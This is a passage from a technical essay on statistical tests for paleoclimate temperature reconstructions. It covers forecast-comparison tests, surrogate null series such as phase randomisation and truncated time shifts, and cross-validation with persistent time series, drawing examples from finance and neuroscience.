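In their rejoinder, McShane and Wyner call Kaplan's argument "a trenchant point" and accept that proxies don't have to predict better than an ARMA model, as long as adding them improves the model's predictions. Elsewhere in the rejoinder, they set a stricter standard, that proxies should improve significantly on ARMA models "whether coupled with ARMA-like models or alone". Requiring proxies to beat ARMA models alone brings back the comparison that Kaplan considers unfair. McShane and Wyner also cite Kaplan's ridge regressions as proof that the proxies are insignificant once one allows for persistence. Those regressions show that proxies predict less well than persistent noise, but Kaplan didn't test the two in combination, so the regressions can't show that proxies add nothing.

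McShane and Wyner compared their ten-component model with and without the two temperature terms. The reconstructions were essentially identical, but their uncertainty differed. Averaging over decades cancels most of the independent yearly errors but not an error in a coefficient, which affects every year. Without the temperature terms, the yearly errors made up about half the uncertainty, so smoothing the reconstruction gave a very narrow band. With them, uncertainty about the coefficients dominated and the smoothed band stayed wide. Leaving out persistence can therefore make a reconstruction look far too certain even when it barely changes the curve. *Reconstructing past temperatures from natural proxies and estimated climate forcings* (2014) notes that the correlation of the errors over time had received little study, although the width of the uncertainty band depends on it.

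### Comparing two forecasts

Economists have long had to show that a predictor adds something to a variable's own history. Their basic tool is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, illustrates it with two forecasts of inflation, one from a survey with a mean squared error of 1.80 and one from bond prices with an error of 1.92. One forecast will have the lower error in any sample, so the test measures whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

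For each period, one takes the difference in squared error between the two forecasts,

d(t) = e₁(t)² − e₂(t)²,

and divides its average by a standard error that allows for autocorrelation:

DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) / n].

Here n is the number of forecasts, h is the number of periods ahead being forecast, and γₖ is the autocovariance of d at lag k. If the forecasts are equally accurate on average, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

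The test assumes that the mean, variance and autocovariances of d stay the same over time. The errors of both forecasts may drift, as long as the drift cancels in the difference, which helps with persistent targets. But a 30-year holdout block still violates the assumption. A persistence model is accurate near a measured year and poor far from one, so its expected advantage over a proxy model changes within the block.

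Small samples cause further trouble. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which tests machine-learning forecasts of Canadian inflation and unemployment against conventional time-series models, multiplies DM by a standard correction,

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n].

If h equals n, this factor is zero, so 30 forecasts, each made 30 years ahead, give no evidence under this test, whatever their errors.

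### Why the larger model starts at a disadvantage

Testing what proxies add to persistence means comparing nested models, where the smaller model is the larger one with some coefficients set to zero. If the extra predictors are worthless, the Diebold-Mariano test statistic no longer follows its usual normal distribution. The predictors' estimated coefficients approach zero as the calibration period grows, so the two models' forecasts converge, and the difference in their errors and the variance of that difference both vanish. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) describes this as a problem for every existing method that compares forecast errors from nested models re-estimated as data accumulate.

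In a record of ordinary length, the estimated coefficients are never exactly zero, and this puts the larger model at a disadvantage. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show why with a little algebra. If ŷ₁ is the smaller model's forecast and ŷ₂ the larger model's, then

e₁² − e₂² = −2e₁(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂) − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)².

If the extra predictors are useless, the smaller model's error e₁ is unrelated to anything in either forecast, so the first term averages about zero. The second term can't be positive, so the larger model is expected to have the larger squared error. It adds the noise in its useless coefficients to every forecast.

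This disadvantage can be as large as the effect under study. In an ordinary regression with independent errors, fitting k useless predictors to n observations raises the expected squared error by roughly k/n of the error variance. With ten principal components and 119 calibration years, the increase is about 8%. The proxy in the table above reduced the error variance by 5% midway through the gap, so a model that needed ten coefficients for the same gain would probably look worse than persistence alone.

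Clark and West correct for this by adding the squared difference between the forecasts back to the comparison:

f(t) = e₁² − [e₂² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²].

The analyst divides the average of f by its standard error and concludes that the extra predictors help if the result exceeds 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, or 1.282 at the 10% level. Clark and West have no general proof that these thresholds are right, but they tried the 10% test in 48 simulated settings with worthless predictors and one-step forecasts. It gave a false positive between 5% and 10% of the time in every setting, with a median of about 8%. The median for the uncorrected test was below 1%, and a test that so rarely gives a positive result will also miss many real effects.

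The adjusted test, however, tests whether the extra predictors would help if their true coefficients were known. Someone reconstructing the fifteenth century has only coefficients estimated from a short record, and with those the reconstruction might be worse than one without the proxies, even if the test is significant. Both the test result and the comparison using estimated coefficients are worth reporting. One could avoid some of this difficulty by adding either the proxies or an equal number of null series to the same persistence model and comparing the two versions, since both would have to estimate the same number of coefficients.

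Diebold thinks much of this effort is misplaced. The 1995 test was for comparing forecasts, and he argues that anyone comparing models should normally use the whole record, because withholding data reduces power and lets the analyst manipulate the split date. One way to compare models on the whole record is the Akaike criterion, which multiplies the average squared residual by e to the power 2k/T, for k coefficients and T observations. With 149 years, ten extra coefficients have to reduce the average squared residual by about 13% to improve the score. The stricter Schwarz criterion requires a reduction of about 29%.

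That is a reasonable alternative for ten components, provided the model accounts for persistence in its residuals. It doesn't work for 1,138 proxies, because that many can fit the whole record perfectly. It also assumes that the relationship between predictors and target is stable, and economists have found that instability is often the problem.

### Stock returns

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the best-known predictors of the equity premium (the stock market's return minus the short-term interest rate). Their benchmark was the average premium up to the date of each forecast. Stock returns have little observable persistence, so this average predicts nearly as well as any simple model based only on their own history.

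For each predictor, they ran a regression on the data available at the time, forecast the next year's premium, then added that year to the data and repeated. They measured skill relative to the historical average with an out-of-sample R², adjusted for the number of coefficients.

Many of the predictors are highly persistent, so Welch and Goyal took their significance thresholds from simulations. They generated 10,000 artificial histories in which returns were unpredictable and the predictor followed an AR(1) process with its estimated φ. They drew the shocks to both series from the same randomly chosen dates, which preserved the correlation between them. Thresholds set this way guard against the kind of spurious regression that Ferson and colleagues had found in stock returns.

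Twelve of the annual models were insignificant even over the full sample. The five others did as follows.

| Predictor | Full-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.20% | −1.72% |
| Investment-to-capital ratio | 6.63% | −1.77% |
| Net share issues relative to market value | 8.15% | −5.07% |
| Shares as a fraction of all new issues | 9.15% | 2.04% |
| All predictors together | 13.81% | −139.03% |

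The regression on all the predictors had the best fit of the five but by far the worst forecasts. The one predictor that succeeded, shares as a fraction of new issues, did so because of the oil shock of 1973–1975. Over the most recent 30 years, its out-of-sample R² was −15.33%.

Information from the future can easily leak into a predictor. A ratio built from consumption, wealth and income had an out-of-sample R² of 16.78% when its coefficients were estimated from the whole record, but −4.33% when they were estimated from only the data available at each date.

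Critics replied that out-of-sample tests have low power, much as climatologists did to McShane and Wyner. Welch and Goyal answer that nobody would propose a predictor that fails in the full sample, so what matters is the test's power among predictors that have already passed in the full sample. They simulated a real and stable relationship for the book-to-market ratio, and the out-of-sample test detected it in 42% of all simulations and in 67% of those where the full-sample regression was significant. They add that if too little data were the problem, forecasts should have improved as data accumulated. Instead, most models did well early and badly later, which looks more like a relationship that changed or never existed.

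This second argument is stronger, because a test with 67% power still misses a third of real relationships. The argument depends on many decades of successive forecasts, and reconstructions offer far fewer.

In an update, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) examined 29 newer variables from 26 papers, along with the original 17, using data through 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in the full sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly. A few still worked reasonably well.

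*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, gives detailed results to 2020. Shares as a fraction of new issues, which succeeded earlier, now has a negative out-of-sample R² in both versions they list. The investment-to-capital ratio, which had failed in annual data, has a significant out-of-sample R² of 2.26% in quarterly data. A measure of company accruals does best, at 16.68% in one version and 12.49% in another. So some predictors pass the test, but it can take decades of new data to find out which successes will last.

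### When the benchmark has nothing left to say

The stock-return studies make forecasts for the horizon an investor would use. A test on annual forecasts shows how well a model forecasts a year ahead, and the historical average is a sensible benchmark at that horizon. A temperature reconstruction has to estimate temperatures hundreds of years from the nearest thermometer reading, but an analyst can test it only within a few decades of one.

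Any persistence model, including the ARMA forecasts that beat the proxies, can predict very well a few decades from the measured data and still be worthless centuries away. *A Methodology for Robust Multiproxy Paleoclimate Reconstructions* (2013) reports that a time-series model without predictors fits the temperature record fairly well but has very little power in a hindcast. In the example with φ = 0.99, the correlation with a measured year 500 years away is below 0.01, so if proxies lose to a persistence model over 30 years, that is little evidence about how useful they are for the year 1500.

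Proxies still need the test. Any success they have over 30 years may come from persistence too, and putting persistence into the model first is a good way to measure only the skill they add.

The persistence terms may also absorb the slow changes that a reconstruction is meant to recover. A proxy that records only the average temperature of the surrounding 50 years would add little inside a 30-year gap, where the measured years on either side already show the general level, but it could be very useful 500 years back. Another proxy might follow year-to-year changes but lose all the slow ones, so it could easily pass the added-value test and still miss a cold century.

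## How to generate null series, and what each kind tests

Comparing proxies with noise requires null series, and so does one version of the added-value test. In McShane and Wyner's tests, the result depended largely on which null series the proxies were compared with. Ideally, a null series would have every property of the real predictor except a relationship to the target, but every method of generating null series loses some of the other properties. If the real predictors score better than the null series, the reason may be a relationship to the target or one of the lost properties.

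*A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) distinguishes two ways to generate null series. One is to fit a model to the original series and simulate from it, and the other is to rework the series itself while preserving chosen properties. AR(1) simulation is the main example of the first, and the other methods in this table use the second.

| Method | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
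| AR(1) simulation | Mean, variance and lag-one autocorrelation | Any longer memory, and the shape of the distribution |
| Phase randomisation | Mean, variance and the strength of every cycle | Trends, jumps and the shape of the distribution |
| Amplitude adjustment | The exact values and, roughly, the strength of every cycle | Trends and jumps |
| Circular shift | The whole series, except where its two ends join | Alignment with the target |
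| Truncated shift | An unbroken stretch of the series | Alignment with the target, and some years at the ends |
| Swapping sessions | The whole series | The link between records made at the same time |

### AR(1) simulation

To imitate a proxy, the analyst estimates its mean, its variance s² and its lag-one autocorrelation φ. The first simulated value comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s². Each later value is φ times the previous one plus new noise with variance (1 − φ²)s², which keeps the overall variance at s². The analyst then adds the proxy's mean to every value.

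An AR(1) simulation describes all of the proxy's memory with a single number, φ. One number is not enough if the proxy combines a slow component with independent yearly noise, as hemispheric temperature seems to. In the earlier example, a component with φ = 0.99 makes up 61% of the variance. The combined series has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.6, and its values ten years apart still have a correlation of 0.55. In an AR(1) simulation with φ = 0.6, that correlation is 0.006. The simulated series would hardly drift, so the real proxy could outperform it without containing any information about temperature.

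Estimates of φ from short records are also too low, by about (1 + 3φ)/n on average. With 149 years of data and a true φ of 0.9, the average estimate is about 0.875, which lowers the correlation at a ten-year lag from 0.35 to 0.26. Both errors make the noise too easy to beat, whereas the climatologists mainly complained that it was too hard to beat.

### Phase randomisation

A series of 149 values is equal to its mean plus 74 waves, which complete 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 74 cycles over the record:

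x(t) = mean + Σ Aₖ cos(2πkt/149 + θₖ).

The amplitude Aₖ is the strength of a wave, and the phase θₖ determines when it peaks. Ebisuzaki (2000) supplies a program for a 1997 method that uses this decomposition to test correlations. The method keeps the amplitudes, replaces every phase with a random angle, and adds the waves up again. The new series has the same autocorrelation as the original at every lag, if one treats the record as a loop in which the first year follows the last. It therefore keeps the slow component that an AR(1) simulation would miss.

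Phase randomisation treats the record as a loop, which is a problem when the record starts and ends at different levels. Every wave completes a whole number of cycles, so a phase-randomised series always ends near where it began. The original jumps where the loop closes, and many fast waves are needed to represent that jump. As Harris (2020) explains in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, randomising the phases spreads these fast waves over the whole record. The null series are then rougher than the original and match a smooth target less well, which produces false positives.

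In the extreme case, two unrelated series both rise in a straight line, so their correlation is 1. About 61% of a straight line's variance is in its slowest wave, so phase randomisation turns it into mostly one large swing up and down. No randomised series can match the other line perfectly, so the test gives the smallest p-value that the number of draws allows, and the two trends appear to be related.

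Harris tested this and other methods on simulated recordings from ten neurons over 200 trials. The firing rates drifted slowly, as did an unrelated behavioural variable such as running speed. An ordinary F-test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Phase randomisation also gave far too many false positives. A similar method using wavelets, which are short waves confined to part of the record, did better but still gave too many.

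Smoothing the data may cause similar problems. Armstrong, Kiem and Kuczera (2021), in *Robust detection of statistically significant correlations in geophysical timeseries*, smoothed two unrelated white-noise series of 100 values so heavily that only slow swings remained. Ebisuzaki's method gave a p-value of 0.008 for their correlation, while a new method that also allows for sampling error gave 0.27. But one pair can't show how often Ebisuzaki's method fails, because even a perfect test would give a p-value that small for one unrelated pair in 125.

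Phase randomisation has also been useful for judging reconstructions. In *Persistence matters*, Macias-Fauria, Grinsted and colleagues (2012) estimated the significance of RE, CE and squared correlations using simulated series with very low to very high autocorrelation. More autocorrelated series produced high scores by chance more often. A positive RE or CE, which researchers had traditionally counted as success, was therefore not necessarily significant. The significance threshold depends on the persistence of the series, so a threshold from one reconstruction can't simply be reused for another.

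Macias-Fauria and colleagues compared Ebisuzaki's method with Burg's, which fits an autoregressive model with several lags. They recommend Ebisuzaki's because it was more robust; Burg's performed worse when the Akaike criterion limited the number of lags. AR(1) simulation has the same weakness, but more severely, because it uses only one lag.

### Amplitude adjustment and trends

Adding up many waves with random phases gives values that roughly follow a normal distribution. Some proxies are far from normal. A sediment series, for instance, might have many thin layers and a few very thick ones. Amplitude-adjusted surrogates keep the original values and change only their order. Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, a textbook, describe the procedure:

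1. Draw as many normal random numbers as there are years, and arrange them in the same rank order as the original series, so that the largest number falls in the year with the largest original value.
2. Randomise the phases of this new series.
3. Arrange the original values in the rank order of the result.

The last step slightly changes the amplitudes of the waves. An iterated version corrects this by alternately restoring the original amplitudes and the original values until the series matches both closely enough.

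The iterated version is valid if the proxy is a stationary Gaussian process (one in which any set of values follows a joint normal distribution) transformed by an invertible function, according to Yuan and Shou's *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (2024). They add that this seems to exclude processes that were not originally Gaussian. Trends are also a problem. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) warns that such surrogates are always stationary, so when they differ from the data, the cause may simply be that the data are not stationary.

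One common way to handle a trend is to subtract it, make surrogates from what remains, and add it back to each surrogate. Another is to randomise only the phases of the fast waves, which leaves the slow ones in place. Tan and colleagues note that the analyst then has to choose the cutoff frequency between fast and slow.

With either method, every null series has the proxy's own trend, so the proxy can outperform them only through its faster variations. This protects well against trends that climate didn't cause, such as a rise in a lake-sediment record due to bridge construction. But it also discounts a proxy's correct record of twentieth-century warming, because the null series contain the same rise. Ammann and Wahl's circularity objection applies most clearly here.

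### Shifting a series in time

The analyst can also leave the series intact and move it in time. A circular shift by 20 years moves the first 20 values to the end. This preserves almost everything about the series, but joins its old end to its old start. If the proxy has risen over the record, the shifted version drops suddenly at the join. The target has no such drop, so the shifted version predicts it less well. In Harris's simulations, circular shifts gave many more false positives than a method that avoids the join.

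That method is the truncated time shift. Suppose both series have n values. The analyst cuts r values from each end of one series and compares the remaining stretch with equally long stretches of the other, shifted by every amount from −r to r. Each stretch is a piece of real data with no join. If B is the number of shifts, including zero, that score at least as well as no shift, Yuan and Shou compute

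u = B / (r + 1).

Yuan and Shou prove that if the two series are independent and the shifted one is stationary, u will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and likewise for any other level. The series don't have to be Gaussian, and the analyst can use any score, including skill on a holdout block. After releasing an early version of their paper, they discovered that Harris (2020) had already proved an equivalent result in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*.

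For the proof, a shift is a winner if it scores higher than every other shift within r steps on either side. Two winners can't be within r steps of each other, because each would have to score higher than the other. Any run of r + 1 consecutive shifts therefore contains at most one winner. If the series are independent and the shifted one is stationary, every position is equally likely to be a winner, so the probability that the unshifted position is a winner is at most 1/(r + 1), or 5% when r = 19.

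Dividing B by 2r + 1, the total number of shifts, can make the false positive rate up to twice as high as it should be. Neighbouring shifts give almost the same comparison, so they are not separate draws.

Yuan and Shou compared their truncated shift test with several others on pairs of independent series from ten simulated systems. Eight of the systems were stationary, or appeared to be. The truncated shift test's false positive rate never exceeded 5% on these eight, while every other test, including iterated amplitude adjustment and circular shifts, exceeded 5% on at least one. Its false positive rate was also acceptable on the other two systems, a random walk and an AR(1) series with a trend, although the proof doesn't cover them. However, it was generally less likely than the other tests to detect a real relationship between linear autoregressive series.

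Yuan and Shou tested whether the ends of 36 ice ages over the last two million years were related to three features of the Earth's orbit. Astronomers can calculate the orbit far into the past and future, so Yuan and Shou could shift the orbital series by up to ten million years in each direction without cutting anything from the climate record. They found a relationship with the tilt of the Earth's axis, but not with the other two features.

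Temperature reconstructions have less room for shifting. All the 2008 proxies reach back to 1800, so an analyst could shift them by up to 19 years either way and compare them with the temperatures of 1850–1979. This would leave out the last 19 years of the target, when much of the warming occurred. A result at the 1% level needs shifts of 99 years each way, which would leave only one of the 199 years from 1800 to 1998 to compare.

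Low power is also a problem. At the 5% level with r = 19, the true alignment has to match better than all 38 others. Proxies that follow individual warm and cold years can reasonably be expected to meet this requirement, but a smooth proxy that follows only slow changes would match almost as well after a shift of a year or two. At φ = 0.99, a series still has a correlation of 0.83 with itself 19 years later. A delayed response also causes trouble. If tree rings reflect the previous summer, the best match is at a shift of one year rather than zero. The analyst can allow for a delay, but has to choose it before looking at the data.

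### Swapping records between sessions

Neuroscientists can often repeat an experiment, so they have the simpler option of comparing a neuron's activity in one session with the animal's behaviour in another. Both records are real and keep all their persistence, but the activity in one session can't be a response to what happened in the other.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) used this method in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode "action values", meaning the reward an animal expects from each choice. Researchers usually regressed a neuron's activity on the two action values estimated from the animal's choices, and counted it as an action-value neuron if exactly one coefficient was significant. But an animal learns gradually, so its action values change slowly, and a neuron's firing rate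 may drift for unrelated reasons.

They simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed random walks, and matched them with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The usual method classified 42% of them as action-value neurons. It did much the same with real neurons that could have had nothing to do with the simulated values:

- 36% of neurons from the motor cortex of a monkey;
- 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats;
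- 43% of neurons from the basal ganglia, the group of brain regions that includes the striatum.

Two earlier studies tried to correct for the problem, one by shuffling activity within blocks of trials and the other by adding the neuron's earlier activity to the regression. With either correction, too many unrelated neurons still passed the test, because neither removed all the slow variation.

Swapping sessions reduced the false positives among the random-walk neurons to about 10%, the rate expected from two tests at the 5% level. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also reanalysed recordings of 214 basal ganglia neurons from an earlier study. The usual regression, now at the 1% level, found action values in 32% of cases. With swapped sessions, this fell to 3.6%, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

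That drop doesn't prove that the neurons encode no action values. Among simulated neurons that did encode them, the usual method detected 42% and the swap test detected 29%. A population in which few neurons encode values, or encode them weakly, could therefore produce a result only slightly above chance. The debate has continued. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* claims in its title that neurons do encode these values, but it agrees that slow changes in both series make a genuine relationship hard to demonstrate.

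Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, found that 70.5% of about 40,000 neurons recorded in 58 mice had a "significant" correlation with the price of Bitcoin during the recordings. Shuffling the prices still left 41.5% of neurons significant, as expected, because ordinary permutation tests fail on persistent series. Using 1,000 stretches of prices from other times as the null series reduced the figure to 5.6%, and the truncated shift reduced it to 4.2%, although Meijer's version calculated an ordinary p-value.

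Harris points out that a useful swapping test needs at least five sessions, since five sessions can be paired in 120 ways and four in only 24. The sessions must also be comparable. If both the recordings and the animal's performance get worse from one session to the next, neurons and behaviour will match best within the same session even if they are unrelated.

A climatologist can't swap sessions, because there is only one Earth. The nearest equivalent is to do what Meijer did with prices and compare measured temperatures with proxy values from earlier centuries. But the 177 proxies that reach 1400 provide only three separate stretches of 149 years before 1850. Even if the correct alignment beat all three, it would be the best of four, which happens by chance one time in four.

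### Randomising the predictors or the target

McShane and Wyner randomised the proxies. Kaplan objected that a standard regression test would randomise the temperatures instead. According to Kaplan, randomising the proxies would suit a model in which each proxy is a response to temperature plus noise. That model matches the physics, since trees respond to temperature, but McShane and Wyner's regression predicts temperature from proxies.

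If two histories are independent, the analyst can get a valid test by holding either one fixed and drawing the other from its own distribution. That distribution is often hard to know in practice. In some experiments, though, the researcher generates one of the series, for example by choosing at random when the more rewarding side switches from left to right. Harris then uses the same random rule to generate many alternative sequences and refits the model to each. This requires no assumptions about how the neurons behave, and it gave the correct rate of false positives in the simulations. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes tests of this kind as "almost foolproof". If the sequence depends on what the animal did earlier, a simple redraw no longer works. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) provides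 a version for that case.

For temperature reconstructions, nobody knows the process that generated either the temperatures or the proxies. Randomising the target requires modelling only one series instead of 1,138, and it leaves the proxies unchanged. But that one series has a single large warming, which a stationary model will rarely reproduce. Proxies that happened to rise for other reasons would then predict the real temperatures better than nearly all the simulated ones, and would pass the test. The score also has to be relative, such as RE or CE, because a simulated target that barely changes during the holdout block will give a low RMSE whatever the predictors are.

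Randomising the proxies avoids the need to simulate the warming, because every null series is used to predict the real temperatures. But Kaplan's warning applies here. With many predictors, even a small error in the persistence of the noise could move the p-value from near 0 to near 1.

### Keeping the correlations between proxies

McShane and Wyner generated each null series independently of the others. Real proxies are correlated, because neighbouring trees experience the same weather and laboratories process groups of samples in the same way. A thousand correlated series therefore contain fewer distinct patterns that the regression can use than a thousand independent ones.

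With independent null series, the random errors in S, Kaplan's table of similarities between years, nearly average out, which is why ridge regression on them behaves like kriging. Suppose instead that the series are correlated, and that r² is the average squared correlation between two of them. If they are Gaussian and equally persistent, the random errors in S are as large as they would be with only

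p / (1 + (p − 1) r²)

independent series. For 1,138 series with correlations of about ±0.1, this is 92. With correlations of about ±0.2, it is 24. Correlated null series would therefore interpolate temperature less smoothly, and their errors would vary more from draw to draw. McShane and Wyner's benchmark was probably somewhat too hard for this reason, although only a new simulation could show by how much.

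Three simple methods keep the correlations between proxies. The first is a form of phase randomisation in which the analyst draws one random angle for each of the 74 waves and adds it to the phase of that wave in every proxy. This changes each proxy but keeps the phase differences between proxies, and therefore their correlations. The second method shifts all the proxies by the same number of years, and the third randomises the target and leaves the proxies alone. The first two also keep any correlation that comes from a shared climate, so the circularity objection applies to them as well.

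### The full test, step by step

1. Choose the target, the score and the split between calibration and holdout years before looking at any results. The next section discusses the split.
2. Decide whether to randomise the predictors or the target, and which properties the null series should keep.
3. Run the whole procedure on the real data. This includes screening the proxies, standardising them, choosing λ or the number of components, fitting the model on the calibration years and scoring it on the holdout.
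4. Generate one null draw. If the predictors are being randomised, this means a complete set of null series, with the same number of series, the same length and the same missing years as the real ones.
5. Repeat everything in step 3 on this draw, including the screening and tuning, and record the score.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are B null scores, and count how many are at least as good as the real score. Call this number b.
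7. Compute

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

Screening is the easiest step to get wrong. To test the 484 of 1,209 proxies that passed Mann and colleagues' screening, a fair null draw would generate 1,209 null series, apply the same screening, and keep however many pass. Generating 484 null series and skipping the screening would bias the test in favor of the real proxies, which had already been selected for matching temperature.

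The formula adds 1 to both b and B because the real score counts as one of the B + 1 scores. If the null hypothesis is true and the null draws are realistic, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among them. With B = 99, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, which occurs when no null draw does as well as the real score (b = 0). Reaching 0.001 requires at least 999 draws. In McShane and Wyner's ten-component test, white noise beat the proxy model in none of 1,000 runs, which gives a p-value of 1/1,001 rather than zero.

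More draws also make the p-value more precise. If the true value is 0.05, an estimate from 99 draws has a standard error of about 0.02, so it could easily come out at 0.03 or 0.07. With 999 draws, the standard error is about 0.007. (The truncated shift test needs its own formula, because its shifts are not independent draws.)

Before trusting the result, the analyst should run the complete test on predictors whose relationship to the target is known. Unrelated series with realistic persistence should pass a 5% test about 5% of the time. Pseudoproxies with a realistic amount of noise show how often the test detects a real signal. Smerdon did this for the Lasso test, but only after the test was published.

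## Random cross-validation or contiguous blocks

How well a null series scores depends on which years the analyst withholds. In machine learning, the usual choice is random k-fold cross-validation, which divides the observations at random into k groups (often five or ten) and predicts each group from the others. Every observation is then used for both fitting and testing, which matters when data are scarce. McShane and Wyner, like most people who test reconstructions, withheld consecutive years. Bürger withheld randomly chosen years and found that proxies usually beat noise on them.

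### Distance to the nearest training year

In random five-fold cross-validation, each neighbour of a withheld year has an 80% chance of being in the training set. Both neighbours are withheld about 4% of the time (0.2²), so about 96% of withheld years have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. If the target is an AR(1) series with φ = 0.9, adjacent years have a correlation of 0.9. When a contiguous 30-year block is withheld instead, a year in the middle is 15 years from the nearest training year, and the correlation between them is 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21.

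There are usually training years on both sides, which helps further. Let a and b be the distances to the nearest training years before and after the withheld year. If the mean is known, the best estimate from those two values leaves this share of the variance unexplained:

(1 − φ²ᵃ)(1 − φ²ᵇ) / (1 − φ²⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾).

When the years on both sides of a withheld year are known and φ = 0.9, persistence leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained. The table gives the share that persistence explains, averaged over all withheld years. The calculation uses no proxies.

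| φ of the target | Random five-fold | 30-year interior block | The same block with 10-year gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 89% | 78% |

A regression on proxies or null series predicts a year's temperature without using the temperatures of neighbouring years. But if its predictors are persistent, their values change little from one year to the next, so a flexible regression that has fitted 1900 closely will predict a similar temperature for 1901. Kaplan showed that ridge regression on many persistent null series behaves like kriging, so on a random split it could come close to the percentages in the table.

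The last row shows that when the target moves very slowly, withholding a block of 30 consecutive years removes little of the advantage, and even 10-year gaps leave most of it.

A random split inflates the raw scores of both proxies and null series, since both benefit from nearby training years. It doesn't automatically favour the proxies, but the inflation is a serious problem for anyone who counts a positive RE as success. The comparison also then tests how well each set of predictors fills gaps of a year or two, whereas a reconstruction has to cover centuries.

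Random splits keep a single jump in level from producing a high RE by itself, because the calibration and holdout years have nearly the same average temperature, which makes RE and CE nearly equal. But with random splits, a trend raises both scores. Although Bürger's calendar-year regression had a negative CE on an early block, its CE would be positive on randomly chosen years, because the holdout years lie along the same rising line as the training years.

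The choice between random folds and contiguous blocks also affects tuning. McShane and Wyner scored the Lasso on blocks but chose its penalty λ by five-fold cross-validation within the calibration years. If the folds were random, this procedure selected the λ that was best at filling short gaps. It used no data from the 30-year holdout, so the final score is still valid, but another λ might have predicted the block better.

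### Leaving a gap around the holdout

Burman, Chow and Nolan (1994), in *A cross-validatory method for dependent data*, proposed h-block cross-validation. It withholds one observation at a time and drops the h observations on either side from the training set. In a record of n years, that leaves n − 2h − 1 for fitting, or more if the withheld year is near an end.

The correlation with the nearest training year falls below 0.1 when h is at least 4 at φ = 0.6, and at least 21 at φ = 0.9. In a 149-year record, this leaves 140 and 106 years for fitting. At φ = 0.99, the nearest training year would have to be 230 years away, longer than the whole record. Burman and colleagues suggested making h a fixed fraction of the record, and added a correction because a model fitted on fewer years predicts less well.

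Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, found that h-block cross-validation can keep choosing the wrong model however long the record is. The remedy, hv-block cross-validation, also withholds the v observations on each side of the central one. The test set is then a block of 2v + 1 years, with a gap of h years at each end, and

n − 2v − 2h − 1

years remain for fitting. With v = 15 and h = 10, a 149-year record provides a 31-year test block and 98 training years.

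Racine proved that this method eventually selects the model that predicts best as the record grows, but only if the training set's share of the record shrinks toward zero. If the training set grew with the square root of the record's length, a 149-year record would leave about 12 years for fitting. That might be enough to choose between two small regressions, but it is too few to calibrate a thousand proxies. An analyst can still use the block and the gaps with a larger training set, but Racine's guarantee would not apply.

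The 10-year gaps in the table cut the calibration period from 119 years to 99. At φ = 0.9, losing those 20 years is reasonable because the gaps reduce persistence's share from 28% to 3%. The gaps make little difference at φ = 0.6, and they don't reduce persistence's share enough at φ = 0.99.

### When random splits are valid

*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) proves that random cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models if the series is stationary and the model's errors are uncorrelated. In the paper's simulations, random cross-validation also compared well with withholding the end of the series and with methods that leave gaps between the training and test data.

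Suppose a model predicts each year of an AR(1) series from the year before. Each row of data contains one value to predict and the previous year's value as input, and the analyst withholds rows at random. If the 1900 row is withheld and the 1901 row is used for training, the training data include the 1900 value, but only as an input, and the model can't look it up when it predicts 1900. The model already uses the series' persistence through the 1899 value. The rest of the 1900 value is new noise, unrelated to the noise in any other year, so the training rows can't help the model predict it.

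The result fails if the model has too few lags, because its errors are then correlated. A model with more lags than it needs still has uncorrelated errors, so the result holds and cross-validation can detect overfitting.

A regression of temperature on proxies doesn't meet these conditions, because its errors include the temperature changes that the proxies miss, and those changes are persistent. Suppose the target is AR(1) with φ = 0.9, and the proxy is the target plus white noise with three times the target's variance. The errors of the best regression on this proxy then have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.68.

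The more flexible the regression, the less accurately a random split estimates its error. A regression with one proxy and one coefficient can't fit the errors in individual years, so a random split would estimate its average error fairly accurately, but a regression with 1,138 proxies and 119 years of data can fit those errors easily. This is another reason a composite with fixed weights benefits less from persistence than the Lasso does.

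McShane and Wyner's ten-component model is closer to the autoregressive case because it also uses the temperatures of the two following years. If its errors were uncorrelated, a random split might measure its one-year error well. But to reach the year 1400, the model has to use its own predictions as inputs hundreds of times, and the one-year error doesn't measure how far the reconstruction has drifted by then.

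### Leakage before the split

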